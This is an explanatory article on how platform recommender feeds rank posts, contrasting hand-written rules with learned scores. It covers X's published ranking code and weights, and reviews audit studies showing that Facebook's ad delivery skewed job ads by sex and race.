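# Learned ranking and hand-written rules in recommender systems, and why harms from learned ranking are hard to audit

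## How a ranked feed is built

A recommender system is software that chooses items from a large stock and orders them for a particular user. The items can be posts, videos, songs, products or advertisements. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, the Twitter timeline, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. According to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Amazon launched the first widely known online recommender system in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, but social media companies adopted the idea only in the 2010s.

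Platforms use such systems because they hold far more content than anyone can look at. Instagram reported that in 2016, before it began ranking its feed, users missed 70% of the posts in it. Showing the newest posts first is the simplest way to choose what users see, and the easiest to understand. Chris Meserole points out in Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* that it also rewards whoever posts most often. A growing platform that sorts by time therefore tends to fill up with posts from its most active users and, eventually, with spam.

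### One request, from inventory to screen

Facebook has described its feed in some detail, and X released the code of its For You feed in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, by three Facebook managers (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), follows an imaginary user, Juan, who opens the app a day after his last visit. Since then, his friend Wei has posted a photo of a cocker spaniel, his friend Saanvi has posted a video of her morning run, a Page he likes has posted an article on viewing the Milky Way, and his cooking group has four new sourdough recipes. Meta, Facebook's parent company, updated its public description, *Facebook Feed AI system*, in June 2026, and the sequence of steps is still much the same.

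The system begins by gathering candidates, which for Juan are the posts that his friends, groups and Pages have shared since his last login. It adds posts it ranked for him last time that he never reached, and posts he has already seen where his friends have since started a conversation. That comes to more than a thousand items. A platform that also recommends strangers' posts may have billions to choose from, too many to score in the second or so before the feed loads. It therefore uses faster programs called candidate generators, each of which fetches a few dozen or a few hundred items that roughly resemble what the user has liked before. Large services run many of these side by side. *Gryphon-v2* (2026), a paper about Yandex Music, mentions more than 15 in that service's production system.

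Facebook next removes posts that break its content rules and marks some others for reduced distribution. A lightweight model then cuts Juan's thousand-odd candidates to about 500. The order of these steps varies. In Meserole's general account, the policy check comes before candidate generation. In either order, a post that is filtered out never reaches the main models, however highly they would have scored it.

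Most of the personalisation happens during scoring. For each of the 500 posts, several models each predict whether Juan will do one thing, such as like it, comment on it, share it or scroll past it. A model's inputs, called features, are pieces of information about the user, the item or the context. One feature on Meta's list is how many times a user has quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts in the past seven days. Engineers train each model to predict an outcome, called its label, such as whether the user commented. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, the companion description for posts from accounts a user does not follow, includes less obvious labels, such as whether the user will take a screenshot, join a group or press the button to attend an event. The event prediction uses the approximate distance between the user and the venue.

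Nearly all of these outcomes are forms of engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Juan watching Saanvi's video to the end counts as engagement, even if he presses nothing.

The predictions do not always agree. Juan may be likelier to like the running video and likelier to comment on the Milky Way article, so the system has to combine them into one number. According to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, the core of the calculation is typically a weighted sum:

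score = (weight for a like × probability of a like) + (weight for a comment × probability of a comment) + …

The multipliers are the score weights. Suppose the models predict a 20% chance that Juan will like the video and a 1% chance that he will comment on it, and 10% and 4% for the article. If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 5, the video scores 0.25 and the article 0.30, so the article ranks first. If a comment has a weight of only 2, the video ranks first, 0.22 to 0.18, even though nothing about Juan or either post has changed. Cunningham and colleagues note that real formulas often contain hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

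Last, the system sorts the posts by score and assembles the feed. If it only sorted by score, someone who often engages with one poster would get a feed full of that poster. So platforms adjust the sorted list, usually with hand-written rules, to prevent problems such as several videos appearing in a row. The adjustments also serve business aims. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a technical paper on recommender training, lists monetisation among the purposes of this re-ranking, along with diversity and fairness.

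A ranked feed determines exposure, which is how often an item, or a kind of item, appears in front of people. If Juan scrolls through forty posts and closes the app, he has seen the sourdough recipe in fortieth place but not the one in forty-first, though their scores may be almost identical.

These four steps still describe most large feeds fairly well, but some companies are trying to combine them into one model. At Yandex Music, a single model replaced both the candidate generators and the ranking stages, and *Gryphon-v2* reports 1.41% more active users in a live test. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the newer generative recommenders, which use a language model to generate the next item directly, and finds that most of them serve as one more source of candidates for a separate ranker. Even OneRec, which the video platform Kuaishou built to replace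 the whole sequence, did best that way. Showing users the model's own top picks left time in the app practically unchanged (+0.01%), while letting a second model choose among its 512 candidates raised it by 0.54%.

### How training works

Such a model is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, which training sets using past cases. Suppose the feed showed Juan one of Saanvi's videos. The features include how often he had commented on her posts before and how old the video was. He did not comment, so the label is 0. The model, using its current numbers, predicts a 0.30 chance of a comment, so the error is 0.30. The training procedure moves each number very slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then goes on to the next case. After an enormous number of cases, the predictions become good on average, even for posts the user has never seen.

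Engineers choose the label, the features and the general design of the model. Training sets the model's internal numbers, which are too numerous to choose by hand. Meserole puts the count at 12 trillion for the model behind Facebook's feed around 2022. Platforms retrain often because predictions become less accurate over time. Much of the new data consists of reactions to what the previous model recommended, which creates a feedback loop.

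Ranking models are good only on average. By Narayanan's figures, the chance that a user engages with any one recommended post is below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok, so the models are usually wrong about any one person at any one moment. They are useful because of their combined effect across millions of people, and Narayanan sees the danger at that scale too.

### Three ways for a post to spread

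Ranking is only one of the ways a post reaches readers. Narayanan distinguishes three models of how posts spread. Under the subscription model, a post goes to the people who chose to follow its author. Under the network model, those followers can also pass it on to their own followers, so it can spread far beyond the original audience. Twitter worked almost purely like this before it introduced a ranked feed in 2016. Under the algorithmic model, following hardly matters, and each user gets the posts with the highest predicted engagement. TikTok's For You page is the best-known example.

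These are idealised types, and almost no real platform uses only one. One reason is that even a service built on following has more posts to show than its users will read, so it ends up ranking them.

A newer reason is that there are too few posts from friends. *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an antitrust ruling in Meta's favour by the US District Court for the District of Columbia, describes how people had moved their sharing from public posts to private messages and let their lists of friends go stale. According to an internal Instagram document, the company was "running out of" friends-and-family posts to show. Mobile video had also become cheap, recommendation models had improved, and TikTok had arrived in the United States in 2018 with a feed that didn't depend on friends. Meta filled the gap with strangers' videos. By January 2025, Americans spent 17% of their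 time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends.

Some changes have gone the other way. TikTok has added friend lists and messaging, and Instagram withdrew some of its changes after users protested. As a result, one scroll through Facebook now mixes posts from accounts the user follows, suggestions from a second system, and advertisements from a third. Anyone who wants to blame the ranking for what a person saw has to consider that the post may have appeared because the person followed its author or a friend reshared it, rather than because a model scored it highly.

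### Why engagement is the thing to predict

Companies care about likes only as a means to advertising revenue, returning users and, in some cases, civic aims. According to Narayanan, none of these goals helps software decide what to show one person at one moment. If someone enjoys an app for six months, then concludes that it has done them no good and deletes it, it is hard to tell which of the many thousands of posts was responsible. The company will also have changed the feed many times in that period. It usually evaluates changes with A/B tests, which give a change to a random group of users and compare them with everyone else, but most of these tests end long before six months are up.

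Engagement has none of these problems. Every post in the feed produces a result within seconds, even if the user only scrolls past. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. Engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another one, and it works well enough commercially. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment, revealed by leaked documents, that gave some users a feed closer to newest-first. Those users' time on the site was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended.

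The kind of engagement a platform picks matters a good deal. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos largely by how likely people were to click on them, and uploaders responded with lurid thumbnails. YouTube then switched to ranking by expected watch time. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more users kept coming back.

User surveys show the weakness of the proxy. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey that asks randomly chosen viewers how well the video they just watched matches their interests. When the company's earlier rules of thumb flagged a video as a match, the viewer agreed only 48.3% of the time. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also at Meta, asked people how likely they were to return for more posts like the one on screen. The answers predicted next-day return better than clicks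 and likes did.

Platforms could train ranking models on survey answers instead, but so far surveys have only adjusted engagement ranking, not replaced it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) urges platforms to move towards training on surveys, and five of the seven platforms at Cunningham's workshop said they already used surveys of this kind. Very few users answer them, so a platform has to train a model to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform at the workshop reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between such predictions and real answers. Meta's survey model did better than the old rules, with a precision of 63.2%, but its features are the main model's predictions of user behaviour, and its output raises or lowers a video's ranking only modestly. Meta also counted higher engagement among the signs that the change had worked.

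A platform can score posts with a hand-written rule or a trained model. In Meserole's example of a written rule, if Nicole has liked Dia's posts more than anyone else's, Dia's latest post comes first in Nicole's feed. Anyone who reads the rule knows why Dia's post is at the top and can object to it. To use a trained model, an engineer chooses a label for it to predict, supplies a record of what users did, and lets training set the model's parameters.

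## Hand-written rules and learned scores

A person explicitly sets the logic and numbers of a hand-written (or hard-coded) rule. If such a rule puts one post above another, someone can point to the line of code, and usually the number, that produced the order.

In learned ranking, people choose the data, the label and the training method, and the model's internal numbers follow from those choices. Engineers can print out all of these numbers, but none of them corresponds to a rule like "dog videos go above the news". To move dog videos down, engineers have to change something in the training or correct the scores afterwards, and then check the resulting feed.

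The journalist Karen Hao (2021), in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, contrasted traditional algorithms, "hard-coded by engineers", with machine-learning algorithms, which train on data "to learn the correlations within it". In Hao's example, a model trained on ad clicks might learn that women click on ads for yoga leggings more often than men do, and then show those ads to more women. An engineer could have written a one-line rule that showed the ads to much the same people, but would have had to think of the rule, write it and defend it if asked.

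Engineers also write the training program, but it contains almost nothing about which posts will rank highest. Narayanan makes this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* by noting that two models trained on the same data with different methods will generally behave more alike than two models trained with the same method on different data.

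### From newest-first to EdgeRank

Newest-first order is a hand-written rule with one instruction and no numbers to set. By 2010 Facebook was using something more elaborate, a formula called EdgeRank, which Narayanan describes in the earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay. In outline it was:

priority = affinity × type weight × time decay

Affinity stood for how much the user wanted to hear from the poster. Facebook's programmers also wrote a formula for that, using facts such as whether the two people had recently interacted. The type weight favoured some kinds of item over others, such as photos over text. The time-decay factor shrank as a post got older, so the feed ran roughly from newest to oldest, though an older post from a close friend could rank above a new one from an acquaintance.

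EdgeRank used no machine learning. Engineers set the type weights by guessing what people would find engaging. The weights applied to broad categories such as photos, comments and events, rather than to particular users or subjects.

Facebook soon replaced it. According to Hao, the company's advertising team had built models to predict who would click on which ad, and the News Feed team wanted to predict likes and shares the same way. Facebook then built FBLearner Flow, which let engineers who knew little about AI train and launch a model within days. By mid-2016, more than a quarter of Facebook's engineering team was using the tool and had trained over a million models.

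EdgeRank applied the same weight for photos to everybody. Learned models were attractive because they could put photos first for one user and events first for another, which nobody could do by hand for a billion people. Narayanan also describes a tendency among engineers to favour learning. If someone proposes ranking posts about work higher during working hours, an engineer might reply that the model will learn to do this if users want it, and that if they would rather goof off at work, it isn't the company's place to stop them. But engineers who reason this way leave themselves few numbers to adjust when the feed goes wrong.

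### Three posts, scored twice

A small example shows what changes when a learned score replaces a rule. All its numbers are invented. A user has three posts waiting: a close friend's photo from yesterday, a fresh link to a news story, and a political argument among acquaintances. A rule in the style of EdgeRank scores them like this:

| Post | Affinity | Type weight | Time decay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
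| Friend's photo | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| News link | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Argument | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

The news link comes first because an engineer gave links a type weight of 1.5. With any weight below 1.25, the photo would have come first. Users who dislike this ranking and newspapers that like it can both identify the exact number to argue about.

Now suppose the platform uses a model that predicts the chances of a like, a reply and a report, and combines them with score weights of 1, 10 and −50:

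| Post | Like | Reply | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.30 |
| News link | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Argument | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.74 |

The argument gets 0.04 for likes and 0.80 for replies and loses 0.10 for reports, which moves it from last place to first. It leads because an engineer made a reply count ten times as much as a like, perhaps to encourage conversation, and the model predicted that this user was fairly likely to reply to this post. Nobody at the platform decided that arguments should lead. If the engineer cuts the reply weight to 2, the scores become 0.22 for the photo, 0.07 for the link and 0.10 for the argument, and the photo leads. The argument overtakes the photo at a reply weight of about 3.7.

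The learned score therefore contains two kinds of number. The 10 is set by hand, and an engineer can find it, explain it and change it. The model produced the 0.08. The full explanation for why it was 0.08 and not 0.02 consists of the model's internal numbers and all the data behind them, which nobody can read as a reason.

Hand-written rules and learned scores also interact. An engineer who gives links a type weight of 1.5 knows that links, and only links, will rise. A weight of 10 for replies raises whichever posts the model predicts people will reply to. The engineer may expect this to promote posts where friends catch up with one another, but will find out what it actually promotes only after the change goes live.

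### What people still choose

Someone has to choose the label that a model learns to predict, and changing only that label can reverse the order of a ranking. In 2012, YouTube changed its label from clicks to watch time. A click had counted as a success however quickly the viewer left. With watch time as the label, a video counts for zero if the user ignores it and one minute if the user leaves after a minute.

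Suppose, again with invented figures, that a video with a lurid thumbnail has a 10% chance of a click and holds those who click for one minute on average, while a cookery lesson has a 4% chance and holds them for eight minutes. The lurid video ranks higher by chance of a click, but the lesson ranks higher by expected watch time, with 0.32 minutes against 0.1. Ranking by expected watch time therefore let YouTube favour videos like the lesson without a rule about thumbnails.

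A label can also favour videos that nobody meant to favour. TikTok treats watching a video to the end as a strong signal, and people finish short videos more often than long ones. Narayanan suggests this may be why clips under 15 seconds continued to dominate TikTok after the company lifted its limit on length.

Convenience also influences the choice of what to train on. YouTube's researchers wrote in 2016 that they had thumbs-up votes and survey answers but trained on what people watched, because they had orders of magnitude more data on viewing.

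Designers then choose how to weight the scores, and the best-known case is Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula of 2018. The company said it wanted people to see more from friends and family and less from media and brands. A model predicted how likely the user was to like, comment on or reshare each post, and Facebook combined the predictions using weights its staff had set by hand, with a reshare counting 30 times as much as a like.

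In 2019 the company realised that viral posts were much more likely than others to contain misinformation and other harmful material. In 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but kept the comment weight high. Narayanan thinks the cut may have backfired too, by helping posts that provoke people into commenting, but the leaked documents that revealed these numbers mostly end too early to check. Narayanan concludes that engineers have very little control over what their ranking does. They had complete control over the reshare weight, but they couldn't tell from the number how it would affect the feed.

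The same formula had a hand-written step that worked against the model. Facebook adjusted each score by how close the user was to the poster, much as EdgeRank had done. A model trained on people's behaviour should learn, without this step, any preference each user has for friends' posts over a brand's. Narayanan interprets the adjustment as a deliberate choice to favour friends and family, giving up some short-term engagement for long-term satisfaction that the model couldn't measure.

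Finally, people decide which models to launch. Hao reports that Facebook's teams try a new model on a small share of users and discard it if engagement falls too far. This test can limit even a model trained to predict something other than engagement. In early 2021 Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "bad for the world" and trained a model to recognise such posts so that the company could demote them. The first version reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, and Narayanan recounts that the company launched a weaker version instead.

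### What X's published code contains

X, formerly Twitter, has published parts of its ranking code several times since 2023, so outsiders can see how the hand-set and learned parts fit together. An experiment with nearly 5,000 users suggested that X's feed can shift political opinions in a conservative direction, according to Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026).

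Twitter's March 2023 release included one easily understood rule, which multiplied the scores of tweets from paying, verified subscribers by between 2 and 4. A person had set those multipliers, and they did not depend on what a reader might enjoy. Narayanan warns in the Knight First Amendment Institute piece on the release that they do not mean two to four times the audience. A higher score brings a tweet more readers, whose reactions affect its later scores, so the final gain could be smaller than double or larger than fourfold. Only Twitter could have measured the actual gain, and it would have had to run a test to do so.

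Twitter's published code did not include the learned part of its ranking system. In a statement quoted in *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), the company said it withheld the training data and the model weights, the numbers that training produces, to protect user safety and privacy. *What can we learn from Twitter’s open source algorithm*, from NYU's CSMaP, adds that key parameters and lists of features were also missing.

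Even the score weights weren't in the main code. Engineers change them so often that they keep them elsewhere, so Twitter had to publish them separately. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) repeat the best-known figure from the published weights, which is that a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like.

In January 2026 X published a rebuilt system. Its ranking model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, and X adapted it from xAI's language model Grok. X (2026) wrote that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system".

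A hand-engineered feature is an input that engineers compute because they expect it to matter, such as how many times a user has replied to an author in the past month. X now gives the model a record of what the user liked, replied to and shared, and the model learns useful patterns from it. This is a real change to the model's inputs, but plenty of hand-written logic remains around the model.

According to X, ten filters run before scoring to remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and others. The model then predicts a list of actions, and a weighted sum combines the predictions into one score, with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. A further step lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, another adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and two more filters run at the end.

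The January release contained the code for all this but not the score weights, a trained model or training data. It also had nothing on how X ranks advertisements, though Elon Musk had promised the advertising code, as PPC Land pointed out.

On 15 May 2026 X filled some of the gaps by adding a program that runs the two main stages, finding candidates and ranking them, from start to finish, and a small trained model to run in it. It also added the code that places advertisements between posts, and a service called Grox that labels posts for spam, subject matter and rule violations. The engineer and writer Ludovico Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, found that the default system still used a weighted sum of 22 predicted actions, not the learned model Bessi had expected. Engineers set the weights, and the code fetched their values from settings that X had not published. X had a learned replacement for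 the weighted sum, but it was experimental and switched off for most traffic.

Bessi also disputes the claim about features. Hand-written code still collects dozens of facts about the user and the post, including an estimate of how much the accounts followed by the viewer and the author overlap, and Bessi says people call this "feature engineering in disguise". The objection is fair for the system as a whole, but it applies less clearly to the main ranking model. Bessi writes elsewhere in the piece that this model receives only sequences of past engagement and coded identifiers for users, authors and posts.

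The score weights came out on 13 August, according to Antipov (2026). The article's Russian headline, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, means that copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, another reading of the code, reports the same ratio and lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. The list of predicted actions had also grown, from 15 in the January documentation to about 60.

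The weights multiply predicted chances, not counts of what has happened, so people were wrong when they divided 234 by 0.5 and announced that one report cancels 468 likes. If the model predicts a one in 10,000 chance that a particular viewer will report a post, the post loses 0.0234 points in that viewer's feed. That is about as much as it would gain from an extra 4.7 percentage points on the chance of a like. Reports are very rare, so the predicted chance of one can affect the order only if its weight is large.

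The August code also contains the details of several hand-written steps, some inside the weighted sum and some outside it:

- An author's best-scoring post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, the one after that 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%.
- X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, and does the same to replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow.
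- When two people follow each other, the reply weight for their original posts rises from 5 to 20.
- A little-seen post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can get a lift to around fifteenth place.
- One filter, written to comply with Brazilian electoral law, removes certain posts from recommendations during the country's 2026 elections.

Together these steps can outweigh the model's predictions. A stranger's third post keeps 0.4375 × 0.75 of its score, or about a third, even if the model gives it the same score as the first. The bonus for people who follow each other still depends on the model, because it multiplies the predicted chance that this viewer will reply. But people wrote all of these steps, so a reader of the code can identify any one of them and object to it.

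This release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, X's head of product, said people outside the company could run parts of it themselves, including the ranker. If the unsigned notes in *What's missing* are right, X still keeps private the live model's trained parameters, the instructions it gives its labelling service, and the auction that selects advertisements. An outsider can therefore tell exactly how much X values a reply, but not which posts the live model predicts a given person will reply to.

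### Cases that are hard to classify

A learned number can look hand-written. Suppose Facebook's engineers had counted clicks for a month, found that links got 1.5 times as many as photos, and set the type weight for links to 1.5. The formula and the feed would be the same as if someone had guessed 1.5. But the weight would be learned by the definition above, because people chose the data and the label, and the number was calculated from them.

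A formula with only a few learned numbers would be easy to read. Learned models are hard to understand mainly because they contain so many numbers, rather than because the numbers were learned. A hand-written system can become almost as hard to understand if it grows to hundreds of terms, as some ranking formulas have.

X's score weights are near this border. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a comment in the code explains that the weights allow for how often people take each action, so whoever set them took account of the data. A team that tries five reply weights in A/B tests and keeps the one with the most engagement is even closer to learning the weight, since it is doing slowly by hand what training does automatically. In such cases, it helps to ask whether anyone can give a reason for the number besides its test results, such as "We want more conversation between friends", which people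 can argue with.

Rules that act on a model's label are harder to audit. Bessi describes an 11-line rule in X's advertising code that allows an advertisement between two posts only if neither carries a "medium risk" label. The rule is easy to understand, but it does not show why a post got its label. The risk level comes from safety labels that a separate service, almost certainly Grox in Bessi's view, attached to each post.

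Similarly, X's published 2025 code requests the labels that Grok attaches to posts, but the model that produces them is not public. Bekavac and Mayer examined the code and found 13 places, including this one, where it relied on something X had withheld.

X also has a filter that removes posts more than 48 hours old. It has the same form as a filter that removes posts labelled as spam, since both drop any post that meets a condition. One way to tell whether a particular removal was a hand-written or a learned decision is to ask what would have had to change for the post to survive. For a post removed at 49 hours, it is the 48-hour limit, which somebody picked. For a post removed as spam, it is usually something the classifier had learned, so the decision was learned even though a hand-written rule carried it out.

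Language models make hand-written rules even harder to separate from learned scores, because people steer them with written instructions. For example, a person might write a rule-like instruction to mark a post as spam if it repeats the same promotion. The model's learned parameters determine what counts as "the same promotion", so an update to the model may change which posts it marks even if the instruction stays the same.

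People also choose where to apply such labels. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X runs 26 checks on posts from strangers that it skips for accounts the viewer follows. Some of these checks use learned spam classifiers that people chose to tune to catch as much spam as possible, accepting more false alarms. The same post can therefore be missing from a stranger's recommendations and still reach the author's followers.

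Newest-first order is a hand-written rule, but it has effects that nobody wrote into it. If a user follows ten accounts, and nine post once a day while the tenth posts 31 times, the tenth supplies 31 of the day's 40 posts, more than three quarters of the feed. Narayanan adds that accounts with a large reach tend to gain even more reach under this order, and that users' demographic biases also affect it, so it is no more neutral than other rankings.

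A hand-written rule can have results that nobody intended, but writing it by hand makes some of them much easier to foresee. Anyone who knows how often the ten accounts post can work out the busiest one's share with simple arithmetic before anyone opens the app.

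## How a model picks up patterns nobody wrote down

Nobody can work out a learned model's ranking by hand, because it depends on links in the data that nobody has listed. A learned correlation is a statistical link in the training data that a model uses to predict, whether or not anyone intended or noticed it. If followers of a gardening page click on seed catalogues more often than other people do, training will raise the predicted click rate for seed catalogues among those followers, even if no engineer knows the page exists.

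Some of these correlations have a stable cause. People who join a group for new parents click on ads for nappies because they have babies, and next year's new parents will do the same.

Other patterns reflect past unequal treatment. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a widely used program for finding patients with high medical needs. The program favoured white patients over Black patients because it used healthcare costs as a measure of need. If a health system has spent less on Black patients who were just as ill, their low costs will look like good health.

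A correlation can also arise by chance. Suppose users can follow 10,000 pages, none of them related to clicks on a certain ad. If a correlation counts as real when chance would produce one at least that strong only one time in 1,000, about ten of the pages will still seem to predict clicks.

Engineers catch many accidental correlations by testing a model on data it did not train on, where those correlations no longer hold. The test doesn't separate stable causes from past unequal treatment, because both can keep predicting clicks. Telling them apart requires knowing how the correlation arose, and click records rarely contain that information. Many real correlations come from both. Women may click less on ads for lumberjack jobs partly because fewer of them want the work and partly because the industry has seldom hired them.

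### Acting on a trait that isn't in the data

Platforms deliberately chose engagement as a proxy, but a model can also find proxies that nobody chose, such as a followed page that reveals a user's sex. According to Hao, Facebook's early advertising models learned to infer categories as broad as "women" and "men" and as narrow as women aged 25 to 34 who liked pages about yoga.

Large recommender systems usually combine such clues in embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar users and items close together. In a simple version, every user and every item starts with a list of random numbers, perhaps a hundred. To predict whether a user will click on an item, the model multiplies the first number in the user's list by the first in the item's list, the second by the second, and so on, then adds up the results. A high total means a click is likely. After each example, training adjusts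 both lists slightly so that the total better matches what the user did.

If each list had only two numbers, an ad might have (0.8, 0.2), Ana (0.9, 0.1) and Ben (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying each user's numbers by the ad's and adding the results gives 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 for Ana and 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26 for Ben, so the ad goes to Ana. Nobody decided what the first number stands for. Users who click on the same things end up with similar lists because training adjusts their lists in the same directions. If men and women on the platform tend to click on different things, their lists become different, and a user's sex can then be predicted fairly reliably from their list.

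Facebook also offered advertisers a tool called Lookalike Audiences, described in *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019). The tool took an advertiser's list of people, identified their "common qualities" and found other users who shared them. If most of the people on the list were men, the tool could find mostly men without the advertiser mentioning sex.

### A job ad and two groups

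An invented example shows how much effect a single proxy can have. A platform has 2,000 users, split evenly between Group A and Group B. When shown a certain job ad, 2% of Group A and 1% of Group B click on it. The model's data doesn't include anyone's group, but it does include whether each user follows a certain page, which 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B do. Within each group, followers of the page are no more likely to click than non-followers.

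| | Group A | Group B | Expected clicks | Predicted click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of the page | 800 | 200 | 16 + 2 = 18 | 1.8% |
| Everyone else | 200 | 800 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 1.2% |

The advertiser's budget covers 1,000 people, so the platform shows the ad to the higher-ranked half, the page's followers. This audience is 80% Group A, which turns a 2:1 gap in clicks into a 4:1 gap in exposure.

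The model's predictions are correct, and the advertiser gets 18 clicks instead of the 15 that a random 1,000 users would have produced. The cutoff widens the gap in exposure. If the platform spread the ad in proportion to predicted click rates, followers would get 60% of the exposure and Group A would get 56%. But a feed or an auction with few places works more like a cutoff, and people just below it don't see the ad.

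The cutoff most hurts the members of Group B who would have clicked. Eight of those ten people never see the ad because they don't follow the page. In Group A, 16 of the 20 who would have clicked see it. So even among people who would have clicked, 80% of Group A see the ad, compared with 20% of Group B.

Deleting the group column from the company's database would change none of this, because the model never used it. If the model had used the column, it would have shown the ad only to Group A, and deleting the column would have helped a little by lowering Group A's share of the audience from 100% to 80%. Real platforms have far more than one proxy, though. Suppose there were five such pages, each followed independently by 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B. If the ad were shown to people who follow at least three of them, the audience would be 94% Group A. With enough pages, deleting the column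 would barely change who sees the ad. It would also remove the data the company needs to notice the skew, meaning the difference between the people an ad reaches and the people eligible to see it.

All of this happens in a single round, before the platform retrains on the new clicks and possibly widens the gap further.

### Facebook's job ads

In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Facebook over discrimination in housing ads. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system, the software that picks which eligible users see an ad, contributed to discrimination. Researchers suspected such an effect at the time but had not been able to isolate it.

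An ad can reach mostly men for reasons unrelated to predictions about men. The advertiser may have asked for men, or rival advertisers may have bid more for women. Ali and colleagues measured the effect of budget by running the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% men at the lowest budgets and less than 45% men at the highest. For their main tests, they therefore ran different ads at the same time, with the same budget and the same eligible audience, so that only the ads and the pages they linked to differed.

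Facebook told advertisers the sex of the people who had seen an ad, but not their race. To infer race, the researchers used voter records from North Carolina, which list it. They uploaded lists of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, then used Facebook's regional figures to work out the race of the people who had seen each ad. About a tenth of the showings fell outside the chosen regions, so the researchers could not use them.

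The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, using five pictures for each that varied the race and sex of the person shown, if any. Every ad had the same eligible audience. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% men and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% women, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black.

This left open whether Facebook had predicted who would respond or had followed the first users' reactions. The researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. When all US adults were eligible, the audience was 58% men for ads with invisible, stereotypically masculine pictures and 44% men for ads with feminine ones. Users couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had almost certainly classified the pictures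 and used the result to choose the audience. In another test, the researchers swapped the pictures on two running ads, one for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics. The proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, without any significant change in how often each sex clicked.

The experiments are strong evidence that Facebook's predictions skewed the audience, but they don't show that the model used a proxy. Most Facebook users have reported their sex to the company, and in a later Dutch case Meta acknowledged that gender data can be part of the algorithm, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The model may therefore have had gender as an input, and an advertiser would see the same skewed audience whether the model used gender directly or through a proxy.

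### The objection about interest

Some differences in audience look harmless. In the same set of experiments, an ad for country music albums reached an audience that was 80% white, and one for hip-hop albums reached an audience that was 13% white. Ali and colleagues accept that the system could be working as intended here, if tastes differ that much. Facebook defended how it delivers job ads in similar terms when the campaign group Global Witness called for British regulators to investigate. A spokesperson said the system tries to show people "ads they will be most interested in".

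US employment law has a version of this defence for jobs, because it allows preferences that rest on genuine job qualifications. If more men than women in the audience are qualified lumberjacks, a platform could argue that a mostly male audience reflects the requirements of the job.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test that removes this explanation. They advertised pairs of real jobs that called for similar qualifications at employers, or in trades, with very different shares of women:

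| Job | Mostly male employer or trade | Employer or trade with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (over half are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith, a car dealer (women hold 17.9% of sales jobs in the trade) | Reeds, a jeweller (women hold 62% in the trade) |

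Both ads in a pair ran at the same time to the same audience, and anyone qualified for one job was about equally qualified for the other. If delivery had depended only on qualifications, the two ads should have reached similar shares of women.

The researchers ran each pair of ads on three audiences. In all nine Facebook tests, the ad for the employer or trade with more women reached an audience with a significantly larger share of women. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine tests showed no significant skew, and the ninth was just over the threshold in the opposite direction. Even with no real skew, nine tests at the usual 5% level will produce at least one false alarm more than a third of the time. However, the LinkedIn tests were weaker. The ads reached fewer people, and LinkedIn withheld the locations of 31% to 44% of recipients in the published figures. The researchers needed those locations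 to infer recipients' sex.

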